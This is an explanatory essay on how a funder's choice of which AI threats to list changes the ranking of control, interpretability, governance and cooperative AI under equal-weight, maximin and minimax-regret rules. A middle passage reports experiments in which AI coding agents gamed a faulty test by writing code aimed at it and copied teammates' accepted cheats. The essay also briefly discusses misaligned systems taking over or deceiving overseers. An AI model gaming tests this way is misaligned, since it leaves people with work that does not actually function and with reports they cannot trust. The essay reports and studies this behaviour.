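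The funder can check this against a recent international agreement. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary was at the talks, so the American government had at least a chance to discuss the text.

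The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing models, publish results that aren't sensitive and warn each other about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to allow independent testing and to have ways to shut their systems down. None of this is binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said there was nothing wrong with the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism is an argument for national rules, which this row includes.

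The Paris Call is consistent with the low payoff estimated against conflict. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign it, and ABC Color reports that the promised tests will concentrate on malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on loss of control. Even if both countries signed, such tests would do little to stop a war in which AI weapons work as their operators intend. A treaty on AI weapons might do more, but it would fall outside the funder's narrow definition.

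### Cooperative AI

War usually does both sides so much damage that some settlement would leave each better off. They may fail to reach it because neither trusts the other's promises, or because each misjudges what the other would accept. Cooperative AI researchers try to remove these obstacles. Some aim to build agents that can negotiate, recognise shared interests and resist exploitation. Others design contracts, reputation systems and mediators for AI agents to use. The agenda also includes helping the people behind the systems cooperate, for example by developing computer chips that would let a country prove it was keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets.

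All of this can work between rivals with no common government, as long as both would rather avoid a war. The funder therefore gives cooperative AI a payoff of 48 against multipolar conflict, the highest in the table.

It is also among the most speculative. Researchers can train simple AI systems to cooperate more reliably, but as of mid-2026 nobody had carried these techniques over to the leading models, and developers were not training their agents to deal with competitors or opponents. A funder could estimate a high payoff because early money may go further in a neglected field, or a low one because the methods may never work outside the laboratory.

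The expert survey offers less support for cooperative AI than it seems to. Three areas of research on groups of AI systems ranked 7th, 8th and 11th, but they belonged to the category "multi-agent interactions", which was separate from "cooperative AI and mechanism design". O'Brien and colleagues found that multi-agent interactions and tests for specific dangers such as cyberattacks were the only categories with every area in the top 30. Cooperative AI therefore did less well, with at least one area outside the top 30.

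In November 2026, Vaid reported the fullest recent experiments on how AI agents influence one another. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents and used six leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Vaid fixed the design and planned analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at a particular test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

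Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each member's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

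Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. One exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated by design. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

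Several remedies helped:

| Remedy | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning from an honest agent, no verdict on the cheat | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings, no verdict on the cheat | 76% | 2.5% |
| Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In another experiment, 82 per cent of warned agents still cheated if the record showed that acceptance, compared with 20 per cent if the record gave no verdict. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from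 the record would help.

These experiments strongly support studying AI systems in groups, because the same model behaved very differently alone and in a team. They also show that simple changes to how agents communicate can work. But Vaid's agents were teammates working on the same task, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Distrust between two states is a different problem from teammates copying each other too readily, so Vaid's results only indirectly support the estimate of 48.

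They are more relevant to the 9 for fast takeover. Misaligned systems would be more dangerous if bad behaviour spread among them, and research on groups could find ways to stop the spread. Cooperative AI could also help rival developers agree to slow down and check that the others had done so. The expected benefit is still low because a single misaligned system may be able to take over without help, and because AI systems that cooperate better could also act together against people more easily.

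Cooperative AI gets 10 against gradual disempowerment. Firms and countries that hand decisions to AI because their rivals do might all prefer to keep people in charge, and an agreement would let them do that if each could check that the others were complying. But the agreement would have to include nearly everyone, and many firms will be happy to hand decisions to AI even if their rivals don't.

The 2 for misuse is the lowest payoff in the table. A terrorist who wants to release a pathogen has no interest in a settlement, and an AI system that is good at negotiating does not change that.

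### Payoffs below zero

All sixteen payoffs are positive, but the definition allows negative ones. A negative payoff means the extra money would make catastrophe more likely if that threat is the real one.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives the clearest argument for this possibility. It calls an AI system aligned if the system tries to do what its designers or users want, and it considers future systems that can outperform people at every kind of intellectual work. Such a system may seize power if it is misaligned. An aligned one will do what the people in charge of it want, and they may want to rule the country. A would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with an AI system that ignores instructions. Better alignment could therefore lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of misuse.

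Some critics of the first half of this argument object that a system may have little to gain from enormous power if a moderate amount would serve its goal nearly as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that some goals have no natural limit, and that a sufficiently superior system might be able to take over with little effort or risk. Another objection is that AI systems may follow a collection of habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They reply that such a system could still plan, and that training may favour habits that include seeking power. They present these replies as plausible but not proven. If the critics are right, the case for a negative payoff gets stronger, because alignment then prevents fewer takeovers and still helps a dictator.

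Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, because some kinds of alignment could reduce the danger of takeover without making misuse easier. But they also argue that many current techniques probably do make it easier. To reduce misuse, they recommend control methods, models that are harder to manipulate and, above all, good governance. These recommendations support giving control and governance positive payoffs in the misuse column.

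Interpretability is harder to estimate. It helps prevent a coup if developers use it to find secret loyalties, but it helps whoever gives the orders if they use it mainly to make models more obedient. The funder entered 12, assuming that the first effect is larger, and someone who thought the opposite could reasonably enter −5. The estimate of 2 for cooperative AI could also be negative, since agents that work well together would be useful to an attacker who needed a team of them.

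Work to make models more reliable could do harm in a different way. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers use "alignment" for several aims that can conflict. People worried about misinformation want models to make fewer things up, but people worried about takeover may object, because a more accurate model is also more capable, and a capable misaligned model is better at deceiving its overseers. The paper doesn't measure either effect. One expert in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had a similar worry that research forecasting new abilities, the area that ranked first, might help developers build more dangerous systems, which could cancel out the gain in safety.

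## Ranking the agendas with two threats, then with four

To rank the agendas with only two threats, the funder needs a single payoff for each agenda against "everything else". The simplest way to get it is to average the agenda's payoffs against gradual disempowerment, multipolar conflict and misuse.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar conflict | Misuse | Sum | Everything else (sum ÷ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
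| Control | 3 | 6 | 15 | 24 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Governance | 30 | 4 | 32 | 66 | 22 |
| Cooperative AI | 10 | 48 | 2 | 60 | 20 |

A simple average is correct only if the three threats are equally likely, given that a fast takeover isn't the real one. The funder has no evidence that they are, but any other weighting would imply different odds. Someone who thought misuse was by far the most likely of the three would enter a number near 32 for governance and near 2 for cooperative AI.

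Averages also describe some agendas much better than others. Interpretability's three payoffs run from 8 to 12, so its average of 10 is a fair summary. Cooperative AI's payoffs are 10, 48 and 2, and its average of 20 is not close to any of them.

The online discussion *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* quotes a stricter condition for merging from a 2009 textbook by the philosopher Peterson, who merges states only if each option has the same outcome in all of them. In his example, a photographer who hopes to catch the actress Julia Roberts in New York, Los Angeles or Paris must decide whether to stay in America or fly to Paris. If Roberts appears in either American city, staying earns $10,000 and flying earns $6,000, so Peterson can treat the two cities as one state without losing information. No two of the funder's threats meet this condition. Governance, for example, gets 4 against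 conflict and 32 against misuse, and averaging the two scores hides that difference.

### Two threats

The merged column gives the funder everything needed for the equal-weight rule and maximin. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

| | Fast takeover | Everything else | Average | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 8 | **24** | 8 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Governance | 12 | 22 | 17 | **12** |
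| Cooperative AI | 9 | 20 | 14.5 | 9 |

Under equal weights, control ranks first with (40 + 8) / 2 = 24, followed by interpretability, governance and cooperative AI. This is also their order against a fast takeover alone. That threat has half the total weight, and the gaps between the agendas are mostly wider in its column than in the other.

Maximin ranks governance first and control last. Control's 40 no longer counts, because maximin uses only each agenda's lowest payoff, and control's is 8, against everything else. Governance's lowest payoff is 12, against a fast takeover. The four scores lie within four points of one another, so the ranking depends on small differences between rough estimates.

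For minimax regret, the best payoffs are control's 40 against a fast takeover and governance's 22 against everything else.

| | Regret, fast takeover | Regret, everything else | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 − 40 = 0 | 22 − 8 = 14 | 14 |
| Interpretability | 40 − 30 = 10 | 22 − 10 = 12 | **12** |
| Governance | 40 − 12 = 28 | 22 − 22 = 0 | 28 |
| Cooperative AI | 40 − 9 = 31 | 22 − 20 = 2 | 31 |

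Interpretability wins even though it isn't the best agenda against either threat. It is a compromise that never falls more than 12 points short.

Interpretability also wins only because governance is among the options. If control and interpretability were the only agendas, the best payoff against everything else would be interpretability's 10. Control's largest regret would then be 2 and interpretability's would be 10, so control would win. Adding governance raises both agendas' regret against everything else by 12. Control's largest regret rises from 2 to 14, but interpretability's rises only from 10 to 12, because it previously had no regret against everything else. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options, x, y and z, in which such effects produce a cycle. When only two options are available at a time, minimax regret ranks y above x, z above y, and x above z. A board that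 compares agendas in pairs may therefore reach a different decision from one that compares all four together.

The three rules pick three different winners from the same table, which is fairly normal. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) applies the same three rules to an investor's payoffs from several shares and also gets three different winners. He calls such disagreement disturbing and thinks it requires arguments about which properties a good rule should have. Even if the funder's board had that argument and settled on a rule, it would still have to decide how many threats to list.

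### Four threats

With the original four columns, the averages and lowest payoffs are as follows.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar conflict | Misuse | Average | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 15 | **8** |
| Governance | 12 | 30 | 4 | 32 | **19.5** | 4 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 10 | 48 | 2 | 17.25 | 2 |

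The best payoffs in the four columns are 40, 30, 48 and 32, which give these regrets:

| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar conflict | Misuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 27 | 42 | 17 | 42 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Governance | 28 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Cooperative AI | 31 | 20 | 0 | 30 | **31** |

Splitting the threats changes the top-ranked agenda under every rule, even though the funder hasn't changed any estimate of what an agenda does against any of the four threats. The top agenda changes from control to governance under equal weights, from governance to interpretability under maximin, and from interpretability to cooperative AI under minimax regret.

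With equal weights, control loses its lead when the list grows from two threats to four, because the weight on fast takeover falls from half to a quarter. Control beats governance by 28 points against a fast takeover but loses by an average of 14 points against the other three threats. On the two-threat list, each margin gets half the weight, so control finishes 7 points ahead (14 − 7). On the four-threat list, the 28-point margin gets a quarter of the weight and the 14-point margin gets three quarters, so governance finishes 3.5 points ahead (10.5 − 7).

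Peterson's photographer has the same trouble. If the actress is in Paris, going there earns $5,000 and staying in America earns nothing. If each of the three cities has a probability of one third, staying earns $6,667 on average and going earns $5,667. If the photographer merges the two American cities and assigns Paris and America a probability of one half each, staying earns $5,000 on average and going earns $5,500. One participant in the discussion called this a sleight of hand, because America had a probability of two thirds before the merger and relabelling the columns is no reason to change it.

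That is a good objection to a funder who switches from four threats to two. A funder who gave each of the four threats a quarter and then merged three of them into "everything else" should give the merged threat three quarters, and governance would still win with 19.5. But the objection doesn't apply to a funder who started with two threats and gave each one half, because that funder never assigned the quarters.

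**Maximin.** Governance loses first place to interpretability because its 22 against everything else included a 4 against conflict. Giving conflict its own column drops governance's lowest payoff from 12 to 4. Control's lowest payoff also falls, from 8 to 3, and cooperative AI's from 9 to 2. Interpretability's falls only from 10 to 8 because its payoffs against the three threats formerly grouped as everything else are close together. Interpretability isn't the best agenda against any of the four threats. Many people would rather have governance's 30 and 32 than an extra four points against conflict, but maximin doesn't take that preference into account.

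Under minimax regret, cooperative AI moves from last place to first, even though its largest regret is 31 on both lists. That regret comes from the fast-takeover column both times, where cooperative AI gets 9 and control gets 40. The longer list adds regrets of 20, 0 and 30, all below 31.

The other three agendas get much worse scores. Interpretability's largest regret rises from 12 to 40, control's from 14 to 42 and governance's from 28 to 44. Each new figure is the gap between that agenda's payoff against conflict and cooperative AI's payoff of 48. On the two-threat list, the funder had averaged that 48 with cooperative AI's payoffs of 10 and 2 against the other threats in "everything else", so cooperative AI wasn't the best agenda in that category. Without cooperative AI, the best payoff against conflict would be 8, and interpretability would also rank first on the four-threat list, with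 a largest regret of 20.

Denœux's investor example shows the same pattern, but a new option causes it rather than a new column. The scenarios are three possible states of the economy, and share E becomes available after the investor has ranked the other four.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share A | 37 | 25 | 23 | 71 | 75 |
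| Share B | 49 | 70 | 2 | **26** | 30 |
| Share C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Share D | 22 | 76 | 25 | 27 | **27** |
| Share E | 0 | 100 | 0 | | 49 |

Adding share E raises the best payoff in the second scenario from 96 to 100. This pushes B's maximum regret above D's, which stays at 27, so D overtakes B. Denœux considers this a good argument against minimax regret, since an investor who would never buy E should not let it decide between B and D. The funder's reversal is easier to defend because cooperative AI is a real candidate, and its 48 against conflict is relevant information that the two-threat list did not show.

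*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* describes regret as a measure of how much worse a decision is because we don't know the true state. The smallest maximum regret the funder can achieve is 12 points with two threats and 31 with four. The 12-point figure understates what the funder could lose, because it compares interpretability with the best agenda against an average of three threats, and only one of those threats can be the real one. If the real threat is conflict, a funder who chose interpretability falls 40 points short of the best choice, whichever list they used. Governance's guaranteed payoff of 12 under maximin has the same defect, because governance's payoff against conflict is 4.

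### Separating one threat at a time

Going from two threats to four separates all three merged threats at once. To find out which of them matters most, the funder can keep fast takeover separate, give one other threat its own column, and average the remaining two. This makes three intermediate lists of three threats each, with the averages rounded to one decimal place.

The first list separates gradual disempowerment:

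| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Conflict or misuse | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 3 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 3 | 27 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 10 | **20** |
| Governance | 12 | 30 | 18 | **20.0** | **12** | 28 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 10 | 25 | 14.7 | 9 | 31 |

Here is the list with misuse separate:

| | Fast takeover | Misuse | Disempowerment or conflict | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
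|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 15 | 4.5 | 19.8 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 12 | 9 | 17.0 | 9 | **20** |
| Governance | 12 | 32 | 17 | **20.3** | **12** | 28 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 2 | 29 | 13.3 | 2 | 31 |

And with multipolar conflict separate:

| | Fast takeover | Multipolar conflict | Disempowerment or misuse | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
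| Control | 40 | 6 | 9 | 18.3 | 6 | 42 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 8 | 11 | 16.3 | **8** | 40 |
| Governance | 12 | 4 | 31 | 15.7 | 4 | 44 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 48 | 6 | **21.0** | 6 | **31** |

The winners on all five lists are:

| List | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two threats | Control | Governance | Interpretability |
| Gradual disempowerment separate | Governance | Governance | Interpretability |
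| Misuse separate | Governance | Governance | Interpretability |
| Multipolar conflict separate | Cooperative AI | Interpretability | Cooperative AI |
| Four threats | Governance | Interpretability | Cooperative AI |

Under both maximin and minimax regret, the winner changes from the two-threat winner to the four-threat winner as soon as the funder gives multipolar conflict its own column. Separating gradual disempowerment or misuse instead leaves the two-threat winner unchanged.

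Two payoffs against conflict cause the change, governance's 4 and cooperative AI's 48. When conflict shares a column with another threat, the funder averages governance's 4 with a 30 or a 32 and gets 17 or 18. Governance's lowest payoff therefore stays at 12, against a fast takeover. Averaging also lowers cooperative AI's 48 to 25 or 29. That is still the best payoff in the merged column, but interpretability's regret there is only 15 or 20, compared with 40 when conflict has its own column.

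Under the equal-weight rule, by contrast, control drops from first to second on all three intermediate lists. Adding any third entry reduces fast takeover's weight from a half to a third, which with these payoffs is enough to move control out of first place. On the list with misuse separate, control trails by only half a point.

Which agenda replaces it depends on the threat the funder singles out. A threat with its own column has a weight of one third, while two threats that share a column have one sixth each. Governance has payoffs of 30 against gradual disempowerment and 32 against misuse, and it wins if either is singled out. If conflict is singled out, cooperative AI wins and governance comes last. This matters because a list of three threats can look like a harmless compromise between two and four. A former diplomat might write "fast takeover, war between AI powers, other", and a biosecurity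 expert might write "fast takeover, misuse, other". With the same sixteen payoffs and the same rule, the diplomat would rank governance last and the biosecurity expert would rank it first.

### If "everything else" means only one threat

So far the funder has explicitly averaged the payoffs across the threats grouped under "everything else." A board member who sees only that heading may picture a single threat and estimate the payoffs for it alone.

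Misuse is the most likely candidate. When Kulveit and colleagues introduced gradual disempowerment in 2025, they observed that discussion of AI risk largely focused on deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides discussions of extinction into two main pathways, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems that adopt goals contrary to human interests. These pairs don't match the funder's list exactly, since loss of control can be slow, but people who have worked with them for years may well think of misuse when they read "everything else".

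A Google DeepMind plan shows how a longer list of threats can shrink to two for sensible reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) names four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately has an AI system do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them alone would not have prevented the harm.

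The plan then deals only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe ones much less likely. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily provide. They also say that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything. A developer has good reason to begin with the problems it can fix, but a funder who can pay for governance or cooperative AI doesn't have that reason and would be wrong to treat misuse and misalignment as a complete list.

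Psychologists have found that people tend to read broad categories narrowly. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students in Britain and the United States questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, an eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Some students read "some types of pets", while others read "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". All three describe the same category, so the answers should have been the same. Across the questions, the average rating was 56.2 for the bare category, 57.3 with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6 with an untypical one such as horses.

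The researchers' explanation is that the students were already thinking of typical examples, so mentioning tarantulas added nothing, while mentioning horses made them consider a case they would have skipped. Another group memorised a list of words that included the untypical example before answering the bare question. Their average was 55.0, so having the example in memory made almost no difference unless the question mentioned it.

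Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai later ran four experiments with 1,115 people, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, and found that the choice of examples matters too. Overall, people gave a category a higher probability when it was described with varied examples (Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city) than with similar ones (Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city).

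The experiments in both papers measured judgements of probability about everyday matters, and nobody has repeated them with payoffs against AI threats. Even so, the results suggest an easy precaution: writing all three threats into the column heading. A board member who read about multipolar conflict last week may still leave it out if the heading is only "everything else".

The rankings show how much this could matter. If "everything else" means misuse, control wins under all three rules:

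| | Fast takeover | Misuse | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 15 | **27.5** | **15** | **17** |
| Interpretability | 30 | 12 | 21 | 12 | 20 |
| Governance | 12 | 32 | 22 | 12 | 28 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 31 |

The rules agree on control because the two listed threats are the ones against which it helps most to watch what a model is doing. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence for control than it looks, although it seems to remove the need to choose a rule. Shah and colleagues' plan fits this pattern, because it relies on monitoring and restricted access against both misuse and misalignment. Control's payoffs against the two missing threats are 3 and 6.

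If "everything else" means multipolar conflict, the rules agree just as firmly on cooperative AI:

| | Fast takeover | Multipolar conflict | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 6 | 23 | 6 | 42 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 8 | 19 | 8 | 40 |
| Governance | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 44 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 48 | **28.5** | **9** | **31** |

Cooperative AI wins even under maximin, the most cautious of the three rules. It scores lowest of all the agendas against a fast takeover, but its 9 there is still higher than the 4, 6 and 8 that the others score against conflict.

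Gradual disempowerment is the third possibility. Jedlička describes accounts of it as an alternative to the older picture of a sudden takeover, so a reader of that literature could easily assume that these are the only two possibilities.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 3 | **21.5** | 3 | 27 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | **20** |
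| Governance | 12 | 30 | 21 | **12** | 28 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 31 |

This reading gives the same three winners as the average of all three threats, though control beats governance by only half a point under equal weights. The match is a coincidence of these payoffs. The misuse and conflict readings show that the meaning of "everything else" does matter, though a board that noticed the match might conclude that it hardly does.

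The spread of top concerns in the study by Saeri and colleagues suggests that experts wouldn't all picture the same threat. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from about 2021, asked 135 researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five named scenarios and "other scenarios". Among the 75 who responded, the median answer for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent, compared with 10 to 12.5 per cent for each named one. Some of them described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had never been published.

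The survey's organisers advise caution, partly because the scenarios were not fully separate, and opinions may have shifted since. Even so, many of these researchers put a large share of the probability into a category that meant different things to different people. Two members of the funder's board could likewise put a large share into "everything else" and mean different things by it, while agreeing on all sixteen payoffs. One would report that all three rules favour control, and the other that all three favour cooperative AI. They might argue about the agendas for hours before realising that they define the category differently.

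## Why splitting a threat changes the ranking

Moving from the two-threat list to the four-threat list adds columns to the table and replaces the average payoffs against three threats with separate payoffs for each. Making these changes one at a time shows that only the number of columns affects the equal-weight rule, while only the new payoffs affect maximin and minimax regret.

### More columns, same payoffs

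Suppose the funder replaces "everything else" with three copies of that threat. The copies are duplicate threats, because each agenda has the same payoff against all three.

| | Fast takeover | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | **12** |
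| Governance | 12 | 22 | 22 | 22 | **19.5** | **12** | 28 |
| Cooperative AI | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17.25 | 9 | 31 |

Copying the column already gives the same averages as the four-threat list, because three copies of an average add up to the same total as the three numbers it averages. For control, 8 + 8 + 8 and 3 + 6 + 15 both equal 24. Copying also cuts the weight on fast takeover from a half to a quarter, and that alone puts governance ahead of control. The other two rules give the same scores as with two columns, because a repeated column can't add a new lowest payoff or a new largest regret.

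With k copies, control leads governance by a total of 28 − 14k points. Control is ahead with one copy, tied with governance at 18.67 with two, and behind with three. As k grows, the weight on fast takeover shrinks towards zero, and control eventually comes last.

Splitting a threat can also help control. A board member who favours control could take the four-threat list and divide fast takeover into takeovers that begin at American companies and those that begin elsewhere, with the same payoffs for both. On the resulting five-threat list, control beats governance by 20.8 to 18, although the split adds no new information about AI.

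### Same columns, different payoffs

Now keep the four columns and replace the copies with the actual payoffs against gradual disempowerment, multipolar conflict and misuse.

| | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16, unchanged | 8 → 3 | 14 → 42 |
| Interpretability | 15, unchanged | 10 → 8 | 12 → 40 |
| Governance | 19.5, unchanged | 12 → 4 | 28 → 44 |
| Cooperative AI | 17.25, unchanged | 9 → 2 | 31, unchanged |

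This time the equal-weight ranking stays the same, but the winners under maximin and minimax regret change. Splitting a threat never raises an agenda's lowest payoff or reduces its largest regret, whatever the payoffs, as long as the merged column holds the averages of the split columns.

The proof for maximin is short. Let u₁, …, uₖ be an agenda's payoffs against the k threats that the funder merges. An average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it, so

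min(u₁, …, uₖ) ≤ (u₁ + … + uₖ) / k

Splitting the merged column therefore replaces one payoff with several, at least one of which is no higher than the original. The other columns don't change, so the agenda's worst payoff falls or stays the same.

For regret, let bᵢ be the best payoff that any agenda has against threat i, and let B be the best payoff in the merged column. B is the average payoff of some particular agenda, which gets at most bᵢ against each threat, so B can't exceed the average of the bᵢ. Subtracting the average payoff of the agenda in question from both sides gives

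B − average of uᵢ ≤ average of (bᵢ − uᵢ) ≤ largest (bᵢ − uᵢ)

The left side is the agenda's regret in the merged column, and the right side is its largest regret once the threats are separate. Splitting therefore never lowers the agenda's largest regret.

For control, the three quantities are 14, 28.67 and 42. The first two differ by 14.67 points for every agenda, which is the average of the best payoffs (30, 48 and 32) minus the best average (22). If one of the three threats is real and each is equally likely, the funder would gain this much on average by learning which one it is before choosing an agenda, but this gain doesn't appear when the threats are merged.

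Both proofs also work for weighted averages, but the regret proof works only if the weights are the same for every agenda. For example, suppose a board that isn't considering cooperative AI fills in the merged column by entering 32 for governance, with misuse in mind, and 3 for control, with gradual disempowerment in mind. Control's regret in that column is then 29, more than its regret against any of the three threats (27, 2 and 17).

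The proofs show which way each score can move, but they don't determine the new ranking, because the agendas' scores move by different amounts. Under the equal-weight rule, a score can rise or fall. Between the two-threat and four-threat lists, control's average falls from 24 to 16, while governance's rises from 17 to 19.5.

### Merging threats without changing the ranking

A funder who has already estimated all sixteen payoffs can still merge threats safely, but the method depends on the rule.

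Under maximin, the merged column should hold each agenda's worst payoff against the threats it combines. Each row's lowest number is then the same whether those threats are merged or split.

Under minimax regret, the funder should calculate the regrets first and then keep the largest one for each agenda. The order matters because the best agenda in any column of payoffs has zero regret. None of the correct merged regrets (42, 40, 44 and 30) is zero, so no single column of payoffs could produce them.

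For weighted averages, the merged threat gets the sum of the separate probabilities, and its payoff is the average weighted by those probabilities. If the threats have probabilities pᵢ that add up to P, the merged column contributes

P × (p₁u₁ + … + pₖuₖ) / P = p₁u₁ + … + pₖuₖ

which is what the separate columns contributed.

| "Everything else" | For weighted averages | For maximin | For minimax regret |
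|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8 | 3 | 42 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Governance | 22 | 4 | 44 |
| Cooperative AI | 20 | 2 | 30 |

Each method reproduces the four-threat scores. Under maximin, the lowest payoffs are again 3 for control, 8 for interpretability, 4 for governance and 2 for cooperative AI. Under minimax regret, including the fast-takeover regrets of 0, 10, 28 and 31 gives maximums of 42, 40, 44 and 31, in the same order. With a quarter of the probability on fast takeover and three quarters on everything else, control scores 10 + 6 = 16, interpretability 7.5 + 7.5 = 15, governance 3 + 16.5 = 19.5 and cooperative AI 2.25 + 15 = 17.25.

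Control's score is also the same on both lists when the probabilities are uneven. If they are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, in the order of the table's columns, control's merged payoff is 6 instead of 8, and its score on the short list is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 6 = 19.6, the same as on the long list.

These methods save space but don't reduce the work, because the funder still needs the separate payoffs before merging them. They also preserve the ranking from one longer list, which may not be the right list, since someone could still split misuse into separate threats.

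### Milnor's condition and Binmore's objection

Decision theorists have long debated whether a rule should react to duplicate threats. One of Milnor's conditions is that copying a column, or deleting a copy, leaves the choice unchanged. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other, because dividing a state into substates then does not affect the decision.

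The equal-weight rule fails the condition, but unlike maximin, it keeps the ranking the same when every agenda gains the same number of points against one threat. Suppose each of the four agendas became ten points more effective against multipolar conflict. This seems to be no reason to change their order, and equal weights and minimax regret both leave it unchanged. Under maximin, however, interpretability's lowest payoff rises from 8 to 10 and governance's from 4 to 12, so governance moves into first place. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) call immunity to such changes "bonus invariance".

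Milnor's theorem, as Maskin states it, is that equal weights are the only rule that has bonus invariance and meets some modest requirements: the ranking is consistent, it doesn't depend on which other options are available or on the order of the columns, and an option that does better in every state ranks higher. A funder who wants all of these properties has to accept a rule that reacts to duplicates. Minimax regret has both bonus invariance and immunity to duplicates, but only because its ranking can depend on which other options are available.

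According to Gustafsson, the economist Ken Binmore considers it a fatal problem for equal weights that they change when a state is duplicated. Binmore asks why, if we know nothing about the states, we should accept a principle that treats copies of one state as different states with equal probabilities. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Binmore objects more broadly that the rule assumes the list of states will never need revision. It would be strange to be so sure of the list while knowing nothing about how likely its entries are. This objection applies to funders, whose lists keep growing as people think of new ways AI could go wrong.

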